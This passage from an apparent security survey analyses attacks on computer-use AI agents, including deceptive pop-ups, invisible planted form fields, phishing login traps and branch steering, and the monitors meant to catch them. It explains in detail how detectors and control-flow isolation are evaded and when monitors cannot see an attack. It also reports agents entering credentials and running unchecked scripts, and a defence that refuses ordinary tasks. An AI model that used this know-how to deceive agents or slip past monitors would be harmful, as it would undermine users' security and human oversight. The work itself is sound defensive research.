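Over all 300 tasks, the rate is 73.0 percent for Sonnet and 48.0 percent for Opus. On the phishing and pop-up tasks alone, it is 83 percent for Sonnet and 52 percent for Opus. The other open models did about as badly as UI-TARS, and none of them explicitly refused a task. Several of the smaller categories contain only about a dozen tasks, so a 10-point difference between two of them means little.

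For Opus, it is possible to calculate how far the rule about three runs raises the rate above that of a single run. Opus did harm at least once in 144 tasks and did harm all three times in 89 of them. In the remaining 55 tasks, one or two of the three runs went wrong. The rate per run must therefore lie between

$$\frac{3 \times 89 + 55}{900} \approx 36\% \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{3 \times 89 + 2 \times 55}{900} \approx 42\%.$$

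That is only slightly lower than 48 percent, because when Opus failed a task once, it usually failed it every time, so a user could not rely on a second attempt going better.

When the Claude models refused a task, they nearly always did so at the first step. Each step after the fifth accounted for only one or two refusals. Ding and colleagues conclude that the models check for danger when they first see the task and seldom check again once they start working. This would be a serious weakness against environment attacks, since a payment page or a false dialog may appear only after many harmless steps. The timing alone does not prove this, however, because a careful agent would also refuse at the first step if the danger were already visible in the first screenshot.

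In the runs, agents failed by missing a disguise, by not checking what they ran, or by recognising a danger and not stopping. Sonnet often mistook a false pop-up for a genuine system dialog. Opus sometimes reasoned about where the dialog came from, concluded that it was not a legitimate Chrome window, and dismissed it. Better reasoning did not help in every category. Opus recognised one site as a gambling site but still wrote a trading strategy guide for it. In the code injection tasks, both models followed the instructions in a project's introductory file and ran the setup scripts without inspecting them.

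Attacks also succeeded more often when several models shared the work. With GPT-5 planning and Sonnet operating the screen, CoAct-1 had an attack success rate of 92.7 percent, compared with 73.0 percent for Sonnet alone. To find out why, the researchers gave Sonnet the planner's list of subtasks instead of the user's request on 43 tasks it had consistently refused by itself. The attack success rate rose from 27.9 percent to 79.1 percent. A subtask such as typing a username looks harmless, so it gives the model less reason to inspect the page than a request to log in to a bank and transfer money does.

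Existing defences gave limited protection. Ding and colleagues tested them on 50 of the 89 tasks that Opus had failed every time, a harder set for Opus than the full benchmark. Adding an instruction to identify and refuse harmful actions cut the attack success rate from 100 to 50 percent for Opus, but only from 98 to 84 percent for Sonnet and from 96 to 90 percent for UI-TARS. The rate did not change for EvoCUA-8B, another open model.

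MirrorGuard, a run-time monitor that reads both the screen and the agent's reasoning, did better. When it detects harmful intent, it rewrites the reasoning so that the agent refuses. It lowered the rate from 96 to 70 percent for UI-TARS and from 100 to 24 percent for EvoCUA. But with EvoCUA, the system also refused 17 of 36 ordinary tasks, so some of that drop came from refusing too much.

The same monitor worked far better on OS-Harm, which includes planted instructions and openly malicious requests. The attack success rate for UI-TARS on OS-Harm was 40.7 percent with the added safety instruction and 1.8 percent with MirrorGuard, compared with 92.0 and 52.3 percent on OS-Blind. The OS-Blind figures cover both clusters, so they do not isolate environment attacks, but they suggest that a monitor that recognises hostile text and requests may miss harm that involves neither.

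### Two tests

Two tests can often classify a doubtful case by how the attack works rather than by what its inventors call it.

In the **removal test**, the tester deletes every imperative sentence from the attacker's content and runs the attack again. If the attack success rate is $A$ before the deletion and $A'$ after it, the ratio $A'/A$ measures the fraction of the attack's success that remains. A ratio near 1 points to an environment attack, and a ratio near 0 points to prompt injection.

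Grammar is only a rough guide to which text should be removed. Imperative labels such as "Enter your card number" should stay, because genuine payment pages also have them. "The assistant's next step is to forward this file" should be removed because it tells the assistant what to do, even though it is phrased as a statement.

The **task-step test** is to judge whether the harmful action would look like a normal step in the user's task if everything on the screen were true. If it would, the case points to an environment attack, and if the action would still look odd, it points to prompt injection.

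The counterfeit electricity page passes both tests, because it needs no instruction beyond the usual labels and entering card details is a normal way to pay a bill. The stranger's order to pay a different account fails both, because removing the order removes the attack and the user never asked to pay a stranger. If the same stranger poses as the supplier and reports a change of bank, the attack passes both. Rewording can therefore move an attack from one class to the other without changing the attacker's aim or the amount stolen.

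Attackers have a reason to make such changes, since an agent may judge the same risky operation differently depending on its relevance to the user's task. *Conartist* (2026) starts from this observation, and its attacks introduce a series of false premises so that each step appears to follow from the last. In one group of attacks in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, the planted text presents the harmful action as a step the agent must take before it can complete the user's request. Another group leaves the action unchanged and replaces only a value, such as a quantity or a recipient. All of these attacks are called prompt injections, but many would pass the task-step test.

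### Pop-ups that instruct and deceive

Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) attacked agents with pop-ups in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*. Each pop-up showed a short phrase that repeated the user's request, such as a call to update a username, above an instruction to click at certain coordinates and a banner that looked like an "OK" button. Agents that read the accessibility tree also received a matching text description. On average, agents based on five models of the time clicked the pop-up in 86 percent of the steps in which one was present. This rate is per step, so it is not comparable with the per-task rates in OS-Blind.

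Varying the pop-up's design partly answers the removal test. An agent that saw only screenshots clicked the full pop-up in 93.3 percent of steps and a blank one in 2.4 percent. When the researchers replaced the coordinates in the full pop-up with "click here", the rate fell to 11.3 percent. Agents that also received numbered labels for the on-screen elements still clicked this version in 72.8 percent of steps, probably because they did not have to work out where to click.

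None of these versions removes only the instruction, so how much it contributes relative to the rest is not known exactly. But the instruction clearly mattered. In 50 successful attacks on screenshot agents examined by hand, the agent's reasoning mentioned the coordinates in 88 percent of cases and the false "OK" button in 52 percent.

A further experiment shows why the removal test cannot rely on grammar alone. The researchers repeatedly warned the agent to ignore pop-ups and instructions to click, then deleted the words "Please click" from the pop-up, leaving only the coordinates. The share of tasks in which the agent clicked the pop-up at least once rose from 32 to 44 percent. The coordinates still functioned as an instruction, but the agent no longer treated them as one it had been warned to ignore.

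The pop-ups do well on the task-step test because the phrase at the top ties the click to what the user wanted. An agent trying to change a username might reasonably press "OK" under a heading about changing the username. They are therefore mixed cases, as are the pop-ups in OS-Blind, for which a model writes misleading instructions to suit each task. Credential phishing is therefore the benchmark's cleanest measure of environment attacks. A bare false dialog with a password field, like the expired session in the electricity example, would be purely an environment attack.

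### Planted form fields

The attacker in *EIA* controls part of a genuine website, either as a dishonest developer or through a compromised software library that honest developers use. The attacker does not know the user's task. On a page with a form, they add a false field that imitates a real one, such as the field for the recipient's name, and make it invisible. A hidden label on the field describes it as the right place to enter that information. Once the agent has typed something and paused for a second, a script sends the text to the attacker and removes the field. The agent then continues with the purchase.

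This works because SeeAct, the tested agent, chooses each action in two stages. It first looks at a screenshot and decides what to do, such as typing the recipient's name. It then uses the page's code to find the element to type in. An invisible field cannot influence the first stage, so the agent forms the correct plan. The attack takes effect only in the second, when two fields match the plan and the agent picks the wrong one.

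Liao, Mo and colleagues tested 177 steps involving personal information, drawn from tasks on real websites. The false field captured the chosen item of information in 70 percent of steps under the most effective combination of model, imitation and position, which placed the false field close to the real one.

This version of EIA is an environment attack by both tests. The hidden label contains a false statement but no command, and typing a name into a name field is a step in the task. Its name reflects how the content enters the page.

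A second version tries to make the agent enter the user's entire request. This never worked with an invisible field, because the screenshot gave the agent no reason to plan that action. When the researchers made the planted text faintly visible, the attack succeeded in up to 16 percent of steps. The text uses capital letters and an invented identity check to persuade the agent. No shop needs a customer's full instructions to an assistant, so the action fails the task-step test unless the invented check is convincing. This version is at least partly a prompt injection.

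### Phishing through a pop-up

*LoginTrap* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that combines a fake site with planted text. The attacker copies a genuine web page and adds a pop-up claiming that the visitor must log in to continue. The pop-up leads to a fake login page, with a description written by a language model to match the copied site. The attacker does not know the user's task or which agent or model will visit the page. The attack succeeds if the agent enters sensitive information that the user has given it.

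On average, the pop-up attack succeeded in 86 percent of cases across language models and in 79 percent across agent designs. These rates are for pop-ups worded to suit each page with the help of automated trial and error, not for improvised ones.

The false login page would pass both tests by itself. The pop-up is harder to classify. Its text presents login as a condition and does not directly ask for private data, so much of it might remain after imperatives are removed. But it also changes the agent's plan, since an agent that came to read a page and had no need of an account now puts logging in first. That would seem like a normal step in some tasks, such as checking a bill, but strange in others, such as reading a public article.

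LoginTrap therefore combines prompt injection with an environment attack. The wording of the pop-up might reveal the attempt to redirect the agent, but once the agent has reached the login page, the monitor needs evidence that the page belongs to somebody else.

### Interface faults without an attacker

*AgentHijack*, by Sun, Zhu and colleagues, is a benchmark of interface faults. It is a different work from the optimized-image attack of the same name mentioned in connection with threat models. It applies nine kinds of disturbance to each of the 369 tasks in OSWorld, a general test of desktop agents, for a total of 3,321 test cases. Some disturbances alter the view, such as pop-ups, subtitles, stray marks, overlapping windows and a changed screen resolution. Others are accidental touches, minimised applications, lost network connections and unexpected requests to log in.

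Nobody is attacking the agent in these tests, but many of its mistakes resemble those seen under attack. The agent UI-TARS-1.5-7B clicked on pop-ups even when they did not cover the button it needed. After an accidental touch, it attributed the resulting change to its own last action. It also kept working without a network connection and tried to get past login screens for which it had no password.

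The two tests cannot identify an attack here, because a real login request and a false one may look the same on the screen, contain no planted instruction and fit the user's task equally well. By definition, an environment attack requires an attacker whose goal the action serves, and the screen does not show whether there is one. These faults are useful as harmless cases in an evaluation. A monitor that flags every unexpected login request would catch the false ones, but it would also raise a false alarm whenever a session had genuinely expired.

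### Cases the tests leave open

The staged refund attack from *Blocking at the Boundary* would pass both tests, because the planted summary contained no instruction and issuing refunds was the agent's job. It is still partly a prompt injection because the user had not authorized the extra refund. The tests cover how an attack deceives or directs an agent, not which decisions the user has delegated.

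Optimized images are hard to classify for a different reason. Zhang, Li and colleagues take an innocent picture, such as a product photo, and make small changes that cause the agent's model to produce a chosen action. That action, such as opening a promotional link, need not relate to the user's task. The picture contains no sentence to delete, so the attack survives the removal test trivially. It exploits how the model processes pixels. Because the image contains no order a person could read and no false claim a person could believe, neither class describes it well unless the attacker also uses it to misrepresent something on the page.

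The table gathers these verdicts. Where nobody has run the removal test, the entry is a prediction from the design of the attack.

| Case | Survives removal of instructions? | Looks like a step of the task? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger's order to pay another account | No | No | Prompt injection |
| Counterfeit payment page | Yes | Yes | Environment attack |
| Pop-up with coordinates and a false "OK" | Probably only in part | Yes | Mixed |
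| EIA, one item of personal data | Yes | Yes | Environment attack |
| EIA, the user's whole request | Doubtful | Mostly no | Mixed, nearer to prompt injection |
| LoginTrap | Probably in part | Depends on the task | Mixed |
| Refund for a falsely reported bounce | Yes | Yes | Mixed, because of the missing authority |
| Optimized image | Yes, trivially | Often no | Neither |
| Interface faults | Not applicable | Often yes | No attack |

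Mixed cases are common enough that a benchmark's name or category heading doesn't reliably indicate what it tests. Chen, Liu and colleagues also note that several benchmarks contain hostile input that persuades or distracts an agent without giving it explicit commands.

### A planner that cannot see the screen

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence that a defence can stop planted instructions without stopping false interface elements. That would make the distinction between prompt injection and environment attacks more than a matter of words.

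Their system splits the agent into two models. A planning model receives the user's request and writes a complete program for the task before either model sees the screen. A second model sees the screen and answers the program's queries, such as where a button is or whether a cookie notice is visible, but it cannot change the program. A planted instruction to e-mail the user's passwords has no effect on the plan, because the planner never reads it and the program contains no such step. The researchers call this property control-flow integrity.

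Because the planner cannot see the screen, its plan must cover everything that might appear. Plans for desktop tasks contained about 40 branches on average, compared with about 4 for AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use well-defined tools. A typical branch gets a description of the screen, checks whether a predicted condition holds, and then acts. About half of the steps in a plan are alternatives that a given run never uses.

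An attacker can also exploit these branches. In what Foerster and colleagues call **branch steering**, the attacker falsifies what is on the screen so that the program takes a branch, or clicks a target, that suits the attacker. The program still does only what the planner wrote. In their main demonstration, an advertisement contains a fake cookie notice. Most plans for web tasks include a routine for dismissing cookie notices, so the program calls the second model to find one. The model returns the fake notice's position, and clicking there takes the agent to the attacker's website.

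The paper calls this cookie pop-up a "prompt injection", but the pop-up passes both tests above. It needs no instruction beyond those in a real cookie notice, and dismissing such notices is a normal part of using the web.

They then tried to detect the deception by comparing sources. Checking the screenshot against the page's code stopped the attack when it used static Google advertisements, because their code identifies them as advertising. The check failed with more flexible HTML5 advertisements, in which the attacker's code can present the frame as a cookie notice. Asking independent models for a second opinion did not catch the false notices without also flagging too many real ones. In another attack, small changes to an advertisement's pixels made the screen-reading model return the wrong coordinates with a plausible explanation. This attack also got past the checks.

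These demonstrations show that the attacks are possible for an attacker in a fairly strong position, who knows the task and the agent's tools and can roughly predict the plan. Predicting the plan matters less for attacks on the cookie routine, since so many plans include it. Steering a bank transfer would take several coordinated deceptions and a much more accurate prediction of the plan.

In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) tested the isolated planner against both kinds of attack. It blocked all 51 prompt injection cases from OS-Harm. On STEER-Bench, a new set of 101 tasks built around branch steering, attacks succeeded against it in 89.5 percent of the cases suitable for ordinary agents, compared with 94.4 percent for a standard agent, in which one model both reads the screen and decides what to do. The contrast between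 the two benchmarks is the clearest evidence that the two kinds of attack need different defences, but it does not measure the difference exactly because the benchmarks contain different tasks.

The isolated planner's attack success rate was 89 percent on a small part of STEER-Bench, with nine attack cases, that uses poisoned content to introduce actions absent from the plan. Isolation should prevent such actions. A likely reason it didn't is that control-flow integrity limits which clicks the program makes, but not what each click does on a page that an attacker has influenced. For example, a program may permit a click on "the continue button", and the model that reads the screen may choose a button that does something else.

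Zingrillo and colleagues respond with a system, COBRA, that attaches limits to each branch before the run begins. A branch for paying a bill might allow requests only to the supplier's address and only for certain fields. A program then checks every outgoing web request and tool call against these limits, regardless of what the screen showed. COBRA stopped all 199 attacks in STEER-Bench and wrongly blocked 4 of 138 harmless cases. The researchers designed the benchmark to exercise COBRA's own components, so stopping every attack in it is weaker evidence than doing so on an independent test.

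On WASP, an older benchmark for web prompt injection, COBRA's protection depended on prior knowledge of the site. When COBRA had only a list of allowed web addresses, it blocked all five attacks that led to another site, but all 14 that misused a function of the permitted site succeeded. With an approved description of the site's functions, it blocked all 19. Keeping the planner blind also makes the agent less capable. Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0 percent of 361 desktop tasks as an ordinary agent and 38.8 percent when it filled both roles in COBRA.

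COBRA cannot check some falsehoods from the request alone. For example, a checkout request that contains only the identifiers of the goods does not include the total price. COBRA must then read the price from the screen, where it may be unable to distinguish the shop's figure from one an attacker placed in an advertisement or customer review.

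## What a monitor must observe to detect each attack

COBRA cannot tell a shop's real price from a false one if both look the same on the screen. Any monitor, however capable, must treat an attacked case and a harmless case alike if it observes the same thing in both. To detect an attack, a monitor must therefore observe something that differs between the two.

### The same-view limit

Let $v$ be the monitor's view in a given case and $r(v)$ the probability that the monitor flags that case. If the monitor applies fixed rules, $r(v)$ is 0 or 1. If it asks a language model, which may answer the same input differently each time, $r(v)$ can lie in between. Either way, $r(v)$ depends only on $v$.

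Now suppose that a share $q$ of attacks looks exactly like harmless use, meaning that these attacks produce the same views as harmless cases and in the same proportions. The monitor then flags them at its false-alarm rate $F$. At best it flags all the other attacks, so its detection rate $D$ satisfies

$$D \le (1-q) + qF.$$

If $q = 0.3$ and the false-alarm rate is 1 percent, the limit is

$$0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.01 = 0.703.$$

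No monitor with this view, however good its model, can detect more than 70.3 percent of attacks at that false-alarm rate. To detect 90 percent, it would have to flag at least two thirds of harmless cases.

The false-alarm rate in the formula has to be measured on harmless cases of the kind the attacks imitate. If one in 50 harmless actions is a payment, a monitor that flags every payment has a false-alarm rate of only 2 percent across all harmless actions, and it catches every attack that imitates a payment. But its false-alarm rate for payments is 100 percent, so the user can no longer pay a bill.

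Often the views of attacked and harmless cases overlap without being identical. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, applies a standard result from statistics to this situation. Let $P_1$ and $P_0$ be the probability distributions of views in attacked and harmless cases. Their total variation, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any set of views. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Then

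$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(D + 1 - F\right) \le \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_1).$$

The left side is the balanced accuracy, which is the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless cases that the monitor lets through. In the example above, the total variation is at most 0.7, so balanced accuracy cannot exceed 85 percent.

The limit can also change during a run. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, built pairs of agent tasks that differ only in one fact that decides whether an action is authorized, such as a line in a policy. Until that fact appears, no monitor can predict a violation better than chance. In their tests, predictions made before that point scored between 0.48 and 0.51 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Reading the agent's internal activations would not help then, because the agent has not seen the fact either. The monitor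 has to wait for the fact or get it elsewhere.

If the monitor can do neither, it can still restrict the agent. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) points out that a system can stay safe by permitting only actions that are safe in both cases it cannot tell apart. On a payment page of unknown ownership, for example, a monitor could let the agent scroll and read the amount due but stop it from entering card details. The bill then stays unpaid until someone establishes who owns the page.

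### The evidence needed in the electricity example

If the stranger's message leads the agent to propose a bank transfer to a private person, the monitor may be able to catch the attack from the user's task and the proposed action alone. If the supplier also took payment by transfer and the monitor saw only an account number, it would also need to know which account belongs to the supplier.

The monitor needs to know the user's task, since the same transfer would be harmless if the user had asked for it. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test of general rules on recorded runs from AgentDojo. The rules checked only the agent's tool calls, and they fired on 70.1 percent of successful attacks and 29.3 percent of harmless runs. In the banking tasks, those figures rose to 97.4 and 79.2 percent, because attackers and honest users both move money.

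To detect the counterfeit page, the monitor needs the page's origin and a trusted record of the correct one. The task and the action don't reveal the attack, because entering card details and paying fits the task. The monitor can't rely on the origin alone, because an attacker can choose a plausible address. The trusted record might come from the user's earlier visits or an old bill, but it should not come from the search result that led to the page, since the attacker may have written that too.

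Even a good record leaves some doubtful cases. Many companies send customers to a separate payment processor, so an unfamiliar origin can be legitimate. If the supplier is new to the user, there may be no record. The monitor can then only hold the payment and ask the user.

The false dialog can also defeat the origin check if the attacker has placed it on the supplier's own page. The address is then correct, so the monitor needs evidence of who put the dialog there or where the password would go. The history may also help, because a session is unlikely to expire within a minute of the agent logging in.

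### Evidence by type of attack

The table extends this reasoning to other evidence and to staged injection. It covers monitors that always see the proposed action. Evidence is **necessary** if, without it, some attacks of that type would look the same to the monitor as harmless use. It is **helpful** if it can reveal some attacks but other evidence could replace it, and **useless** if it can be identical in an attack and in harmless use. These ratings are based on the design of the attacks, not on an experiment.

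| Evidence | Planted instruction | Staged injection | Counterfeit page | False control on a genuine page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's task | Necessary: another user might want the same payment | Necessary: shows which decisions the user delegated | Necessary: names the company to be paid | Useless: the requested entry fits the task |
| Page text and code | Helpful: may contain the order, but the attacker can reword it | Helpful: contains the false claim, which may look like a normal record | Useless: the attacker can copy it | Helpful: can reveal an extra or invisible field |
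| Screenshot | Helpful: shows visible orders but not hidden ones | Useless: the screen looks normal at the harmful step | Useless: the attacker can copy it | Helpful: shows a false dialog but not an invisible field |
| Origin | Helpful: shows when the agent strays to an unrelated site | Useless: every step can take place on trusted sites | Necessary: may be the only visible difference | Useless: the page's address is genuine |
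| History | Helpful: shows a change of course after the agent reads a message | Necessary: the cause lies several steps back | Helpful: shows what led the agent to the page | Helpful: shows whether a login request is plausible |
| Source of each piece of content | Helpful: shows that a stranger wrote the order | Necessary: separates a planted claim from a genuine record | Useless: adds nothing to the origin | Helpful: separates the site's dialog from an advertiser's |
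| True target of the click | Useless: the button does what its label suggests | Useless: the button does what its label suggests | Helpful: can reveal the address before the agent opens the page | Necessary: shows where the entered data would go |

The origin is easy to obtain because the browser records it for every page. A monitor should take the address from the browser rather than from the image, because a page can display a picture of an address bar.

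However, an origin does not identify who wrote each part of a page, because a forum serves its own buttons and a stranger's comment from the same address. The agent may not be able to supply this information either. Jones, Severi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents*, examined OpenAI's Operator and several other agents at Microsoft and found that the agents did not track where their input came from or verify that a button's function matched its label. A monitor for such an agent has to use the browser or the operating system to determine where input came from and what a button does.

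### Detectors that read text and detectors that read images

A monitor may observe the evidence of an attack and still miss the attack. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark first released in October 2025, compared text-based and image-based detectors. It used 991 malicious text samples and 2,022 malicious images collected from published attacks, along with harmless examples of both.

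The best single text detector and the best single image detector both used GPT-4o from 2024. The text detector, PromptArmor, used it to check whether a piece of text contained a malicious instruction, while the image detector used it to examine an image. The table gives their detection rates.

| Attack | GPT-4o reading text | GPT-4o reading screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| Pop-ups with coordinates and a false "OK" | 0.9% | 75.5% |
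| Forum posts and software issue reports from WASP | 60.7% | 92.9% |
| EIA, with an explicit instruction | 91.9% | 77.6% |
| EIA, without an explicit instruction | 0% | Not tested |
| Invisible changes to a page's pixels | Not tested | 0% |

The false-alarm rates were about 0.1 percent for text and 0.3 percent for screenshots. The pop-ups follow the design of Zhang, Yu and Yang, described in the previous section. Each of the five text detectors found less than 1 percent of them, and raising an alarm whenever any of the five did caught only 1.4 percent. Liu, Wang and colleagues think that the other text in the pop-up obscured the instruction, while the visible change to the page helped the image detectors.

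The text detectors received the pop-up's text, so the same-view limit does not explain their failure on pop-ups. The limit does apply to image detectors on the invisible form fields in EIA. The researchers left fields that did not change the screenshot out of the image test because an image detector could not have found them. Text detectors could have found the fields' false labels, but all of them missed every label that contained no explicit instruction.

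An attacker can exploit this dependence on explicit instructions. Rewriting the WASP text by hand to remove the instructions but keep its purpose lowered PromptArmor's detection rate from 70 to 36 percent.

Later results show that screenshots are not always the better view. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) presents 38,675 attacked web pages, each paired with a clean copy. Most of the injections came from real websites. Every page is available as HTML, simplified text, an accessibility tree and a screenshot, and the researchers checked that the injection appeared in all four.

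They report accuracy and false-alarm rates. The test has equal numbers of clean and attacked pages, so the detection rate follows from these two figures. Each table cell gives the detection rate, then the false-alarm rate.

| Detector | HTML | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.0% / 1.4% | 91.9% / 5.8% | 92.8% / 6.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.5% / 14.3% | 96.1% / 13.8% | Not tested |
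| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 97.2% / 45.9% | 90.1% / 26.4% | 83.2% / 28.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.8% / 66.9% | 97.5% / 71.1% | 64.3% / 33.8% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 94.8% / 48.4% | 90.0% / 39.5% | 25.0% / 6.7% |

BrowseSafe-Guard is a pair of small models, one for text and one for screenshots. The researchers trained both on other pages from the same collection, so some of BrowseSafe-Guard's lead may come from familiarity with the material. The remaining models received only a prompt asking them to detect injections. All three that were tested on both formats detected fewer attacks in screenshots than in HTML. However, two of them also raised far fewer false alarms on screenshots than would be expected from their HTML results, and GPT-5.4 nano raised almost no alarms on screenshots.

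The contrast with WAInjectBench probably reflects differences in the attacks as well as the models. A pop-up dominates a screenshot, whereas an injected sentence on a long page can be hard to spot in one. Results also vary between forms of text. Of the attacks that GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, detected, 18 percent were detected in only one of the three text views. Raising an alarm whenever the model detected an attack in any view would have increased its detection rate from 73.7 percent in its best single view to 87.7 percent, but it would also have included every false alarm from all three views.

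The collection is less informative about environment attacks. Three language models cast six votes on whether each page contained an instruction meant to redirect an agent, and only pages with at least four votes in favour were included. This rule excludes attacks that the models cannot recognise. It also excludes most counterfeit pages, because they contain no such instruction.

### Clicks whose effect the agent misjudges

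For a click, the proposed action is often just a pair of coordinates, which mean nothing without the screen beneath them. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Confused Deputy*, study cases in which the agent's perception of the screen departs from its true state. In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that somebody tricks into misusing its authority. Here the agent clicks a point where it perceives one element, but on the real screen that point belongs to another:

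$$e_{\text{perceived}} \neq e_{\text{actual}}.$$

This can happen because the model misjudges a button's position, because the screen changes before the click, or because somebody alters the screenshot on its way to the model. The researchers demonstrate the last possibility with eight lines of code that swap the pictures of two buttons, one that acknowledges a security alert and one that resets login credentials. A model that tried to acknowledge the alert would reset the credentials instead. The demonstration used a script instead of a model, and the script clicked where a model would be expected to click.

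The proposed check runs outside the agent and uses two channels. The image channel crops the area around the click and compares it with stored pictures of permitted and restricted buttons. The text channel compares the agent's stated reasoning with descriptions of safe and dangerous actions. In the basic version, the check blocks the click if the closest match in either channel is a dangerous example.

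The largest test used 260 screenshots from 26 professional applications. For each one, the researchers simulated a correct click and three misplaced ones, for a total of 1,040 cases. The image channel alone detected 83.1 percent of the misplaced clicks. Using the text channel as an additional reason to block raised the detection rate to 87.4 percent, and the false-alarm rate stayed at 11.2 percent. That is high for a check on every click. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten correct clicks would be

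$$1 - (1 - 0.112)^{10} \approx 70\%.$$

Another test used 20 cases with neutral buttons, such as "Send", which look the same in harmful and harmless use. The image channel detected none of the harmful cases, as the same-view limit predicts. The text channel detected all of them with no false alarms, but the reasoning in these cases described the harm openly, for example as sending stolen keys. An agent on a counterfeit payment page would describe itself as paying the electricity bill, so the text channel would have nothing to detect.

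The researchers also recreated 13 scenarios from OS-Harm. The check blocked all seven harmful clicks and two of the six harmless ones. Only one of the seven involved a real mismatch, in which the agent meant to press "Cancel" but hit "Install Now". In the other six, the check blocked the click because the button itself looked dangerous. One false alarm was for a legitimate "Send" button identical to one in a harmful case. Liu, He and colleagues acknowledge that no check of individual buttons could avoid this error.

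For this check, the monitor also needs its own screenshot, captured directly from the display. If the compromised program gives the monitor the same altered screenshot that it gave the model, the monitor will make the same mistake.

Even an authentic screenshot may not reveal what a button does. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, tested pop-ups with ordinary wording, such as a notice that the session has expired. Each pop-up's button leads to a page or file from the attacker, but the destination appears only in the page's code. The researchers call these attacks visual prompt injection, though many of the pop-ups would count as environment attacks under the previous section's tests. The attacks succeeded in about 90 percent of runs without a defence. Three detectors taken from WAInjectBench never raised an alarm.

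Another detector, retrained on these pop-ups, stopped every attack, but its false-alarm rate on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1 percent to 38.9 percent for agents that see only screenshots and to 76.7 percent for agents that also receive page elements. The harmless pop-ups were worded differently from the attacks, so a better detector might separate them, but this one seems to have learned to flag pop-ups in general. A monitor could tell them apart more directly by comparing the button's destination with a trusted record.

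A monitor that compared each action with the user's task did only somewhat better. It reduced the attack success rate from 89.3 to 70.4 percent for one type of agent and from 92.0 to 60.9 percent for the other. It often rejected clicks on offers to enable notifications or install a browser extension, which have little to do with the task. Signing in or passing a security check is easier to mistake for a necessary step.

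The true target can also change after the agent has chosen it, and two papers develop last-moment checks like the one in OpenAI's sample code. For desktops, *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) proposes taking a fresh screenshot just before each action. It combines several comparisons, because comparing the whole screen can raise false alarms over a clock or a blinking cursor, while comparing only the area around the click misses changes elsewhere. For browsers, *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) proposes monitoring the page's structure and layout, and pausing to notify the user of any relevant change. Both methods detect differences between the screen the agent saw and the screen it is about to act on, so they do not detect a page that was false from the beginning.

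### The cost of a wider view

A monitor that reads more can notice more differences, but many are harmless. Xu measured this trade-off in a simpler setting, where an assistant serves several customers and might reveal one customer's data to another. The monitor repeats a request with the other customer's data changed and compares the two answers. When it compared only the field the customer asked about, it missed 98.6 percent of leaks elsewhere in the answer. When it compared everything, it flagged 75.7 percent of clean traffic, mostly because wording varies between runs.

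A monitor that reads more of a web page is also more likely to raise a false alarm. In WAInjectBench, the combined text detector raised false alarms on 2.5 percent of harmless comments and issue reports, and the pages contained an average of 6.7 of these texts. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculate that, if the errors were independent, about 15.5 percent of harmless pages would trigger an alarm.

A monitor that observes more also sees more of the user's private data. One that checks the inbox for planted instructions reads the user's other messages too, and one that keeps a full history may store bank statements and medical records. *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (2026) recommends weighing what a monitor can observe against the need to collect little data, restrict access to it and limit how long the system keeps it. The raw material for BrowseSafe++ was more than a million pages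 that a deployed browser agent had read for its users. Chen, Zhang and colleagues had to mask personal details and rewrite the pages around the injections before publishing anything.

Reading more can also take time and money. The check by Liu, He and colleagues, which examines a small picture and a short text, takes about 14 milliseconds per click on a powerful graphics processor. BrowseSafe-Guard costs about $0.18 to check 1,000 pages, while the large general models in the same comparison cost between $18.95 and $180.61. A longer check can also weaken the protection, because the screen has more time to change before the click.

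The most serious security drawback of letting a monitor see more is that the attacker's text may persuade the monitor as well as the agent. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes the User Alignment Critic, a separate model that approves or rejects each action the agent proposes. To keep attackers from persuading the critic, Google shows it only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content, so text on a page cannot reach it directly. Google Cloud also describes the critic as analysing only metadata.

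Parker acknowledges that the critic has less context as a result, but argues that its job is also simpler. This is a reasonable tradeoff for many planted instructions, since the critic can compare an unexpected transfer with the user's goal without reading the message that prompted it. A page may still influence the critic if the metadata contain values that the agent copied from it. A counterfeit payment page is harder for the critic to detect because the proposed action matches the user's goal.

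Chrome therefore has other components that receive different information. A classifier checks every page for prompt injections while the agent's main model is planning, which limits the added delay. Chrome also scans pages for conventional scams. Another component restricts the agent to origins relevant to the task, and it too decides without access to untrusted page content. However, an origin can seem relevant without belonging to the right company. A look-alike address for an electricity supplier could seem relevant to paying an electricity bill, so the component would still need a trusted record of the supplier's real address to reject it reliably.

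## When the monitor has no access to the user's credentials

A monitor with a trusted record of the supplier's address can detect a counterfeit payment page. If it also had access to the user's password, it could detect when the agent was about to send it to the wrong site. Many monitors won't have this access, often for good reason, because a component that stores every password is worth attacking.

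"Credentials are unavailable" can mean that the monitor does not know the secret values, that the agent holds no credentials in the task, or that the test environment contains none. Particular designs make each of these assumptions, but none is a standard part of the threat model for environment attacks.

*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) describes a monitor that can work without the user's real credentials. The system keeps them in a store for the software that runs the agent's tools, and puts decoys, called honeytokens, in the text that the model reads. A decoy in the model's output indicates a leak. The design does not cover credentials that the model passes to a tool as structured arguments. This is a serious gap for computer-use agents, which usually enter a password through a typing action that takes the text as its argument.

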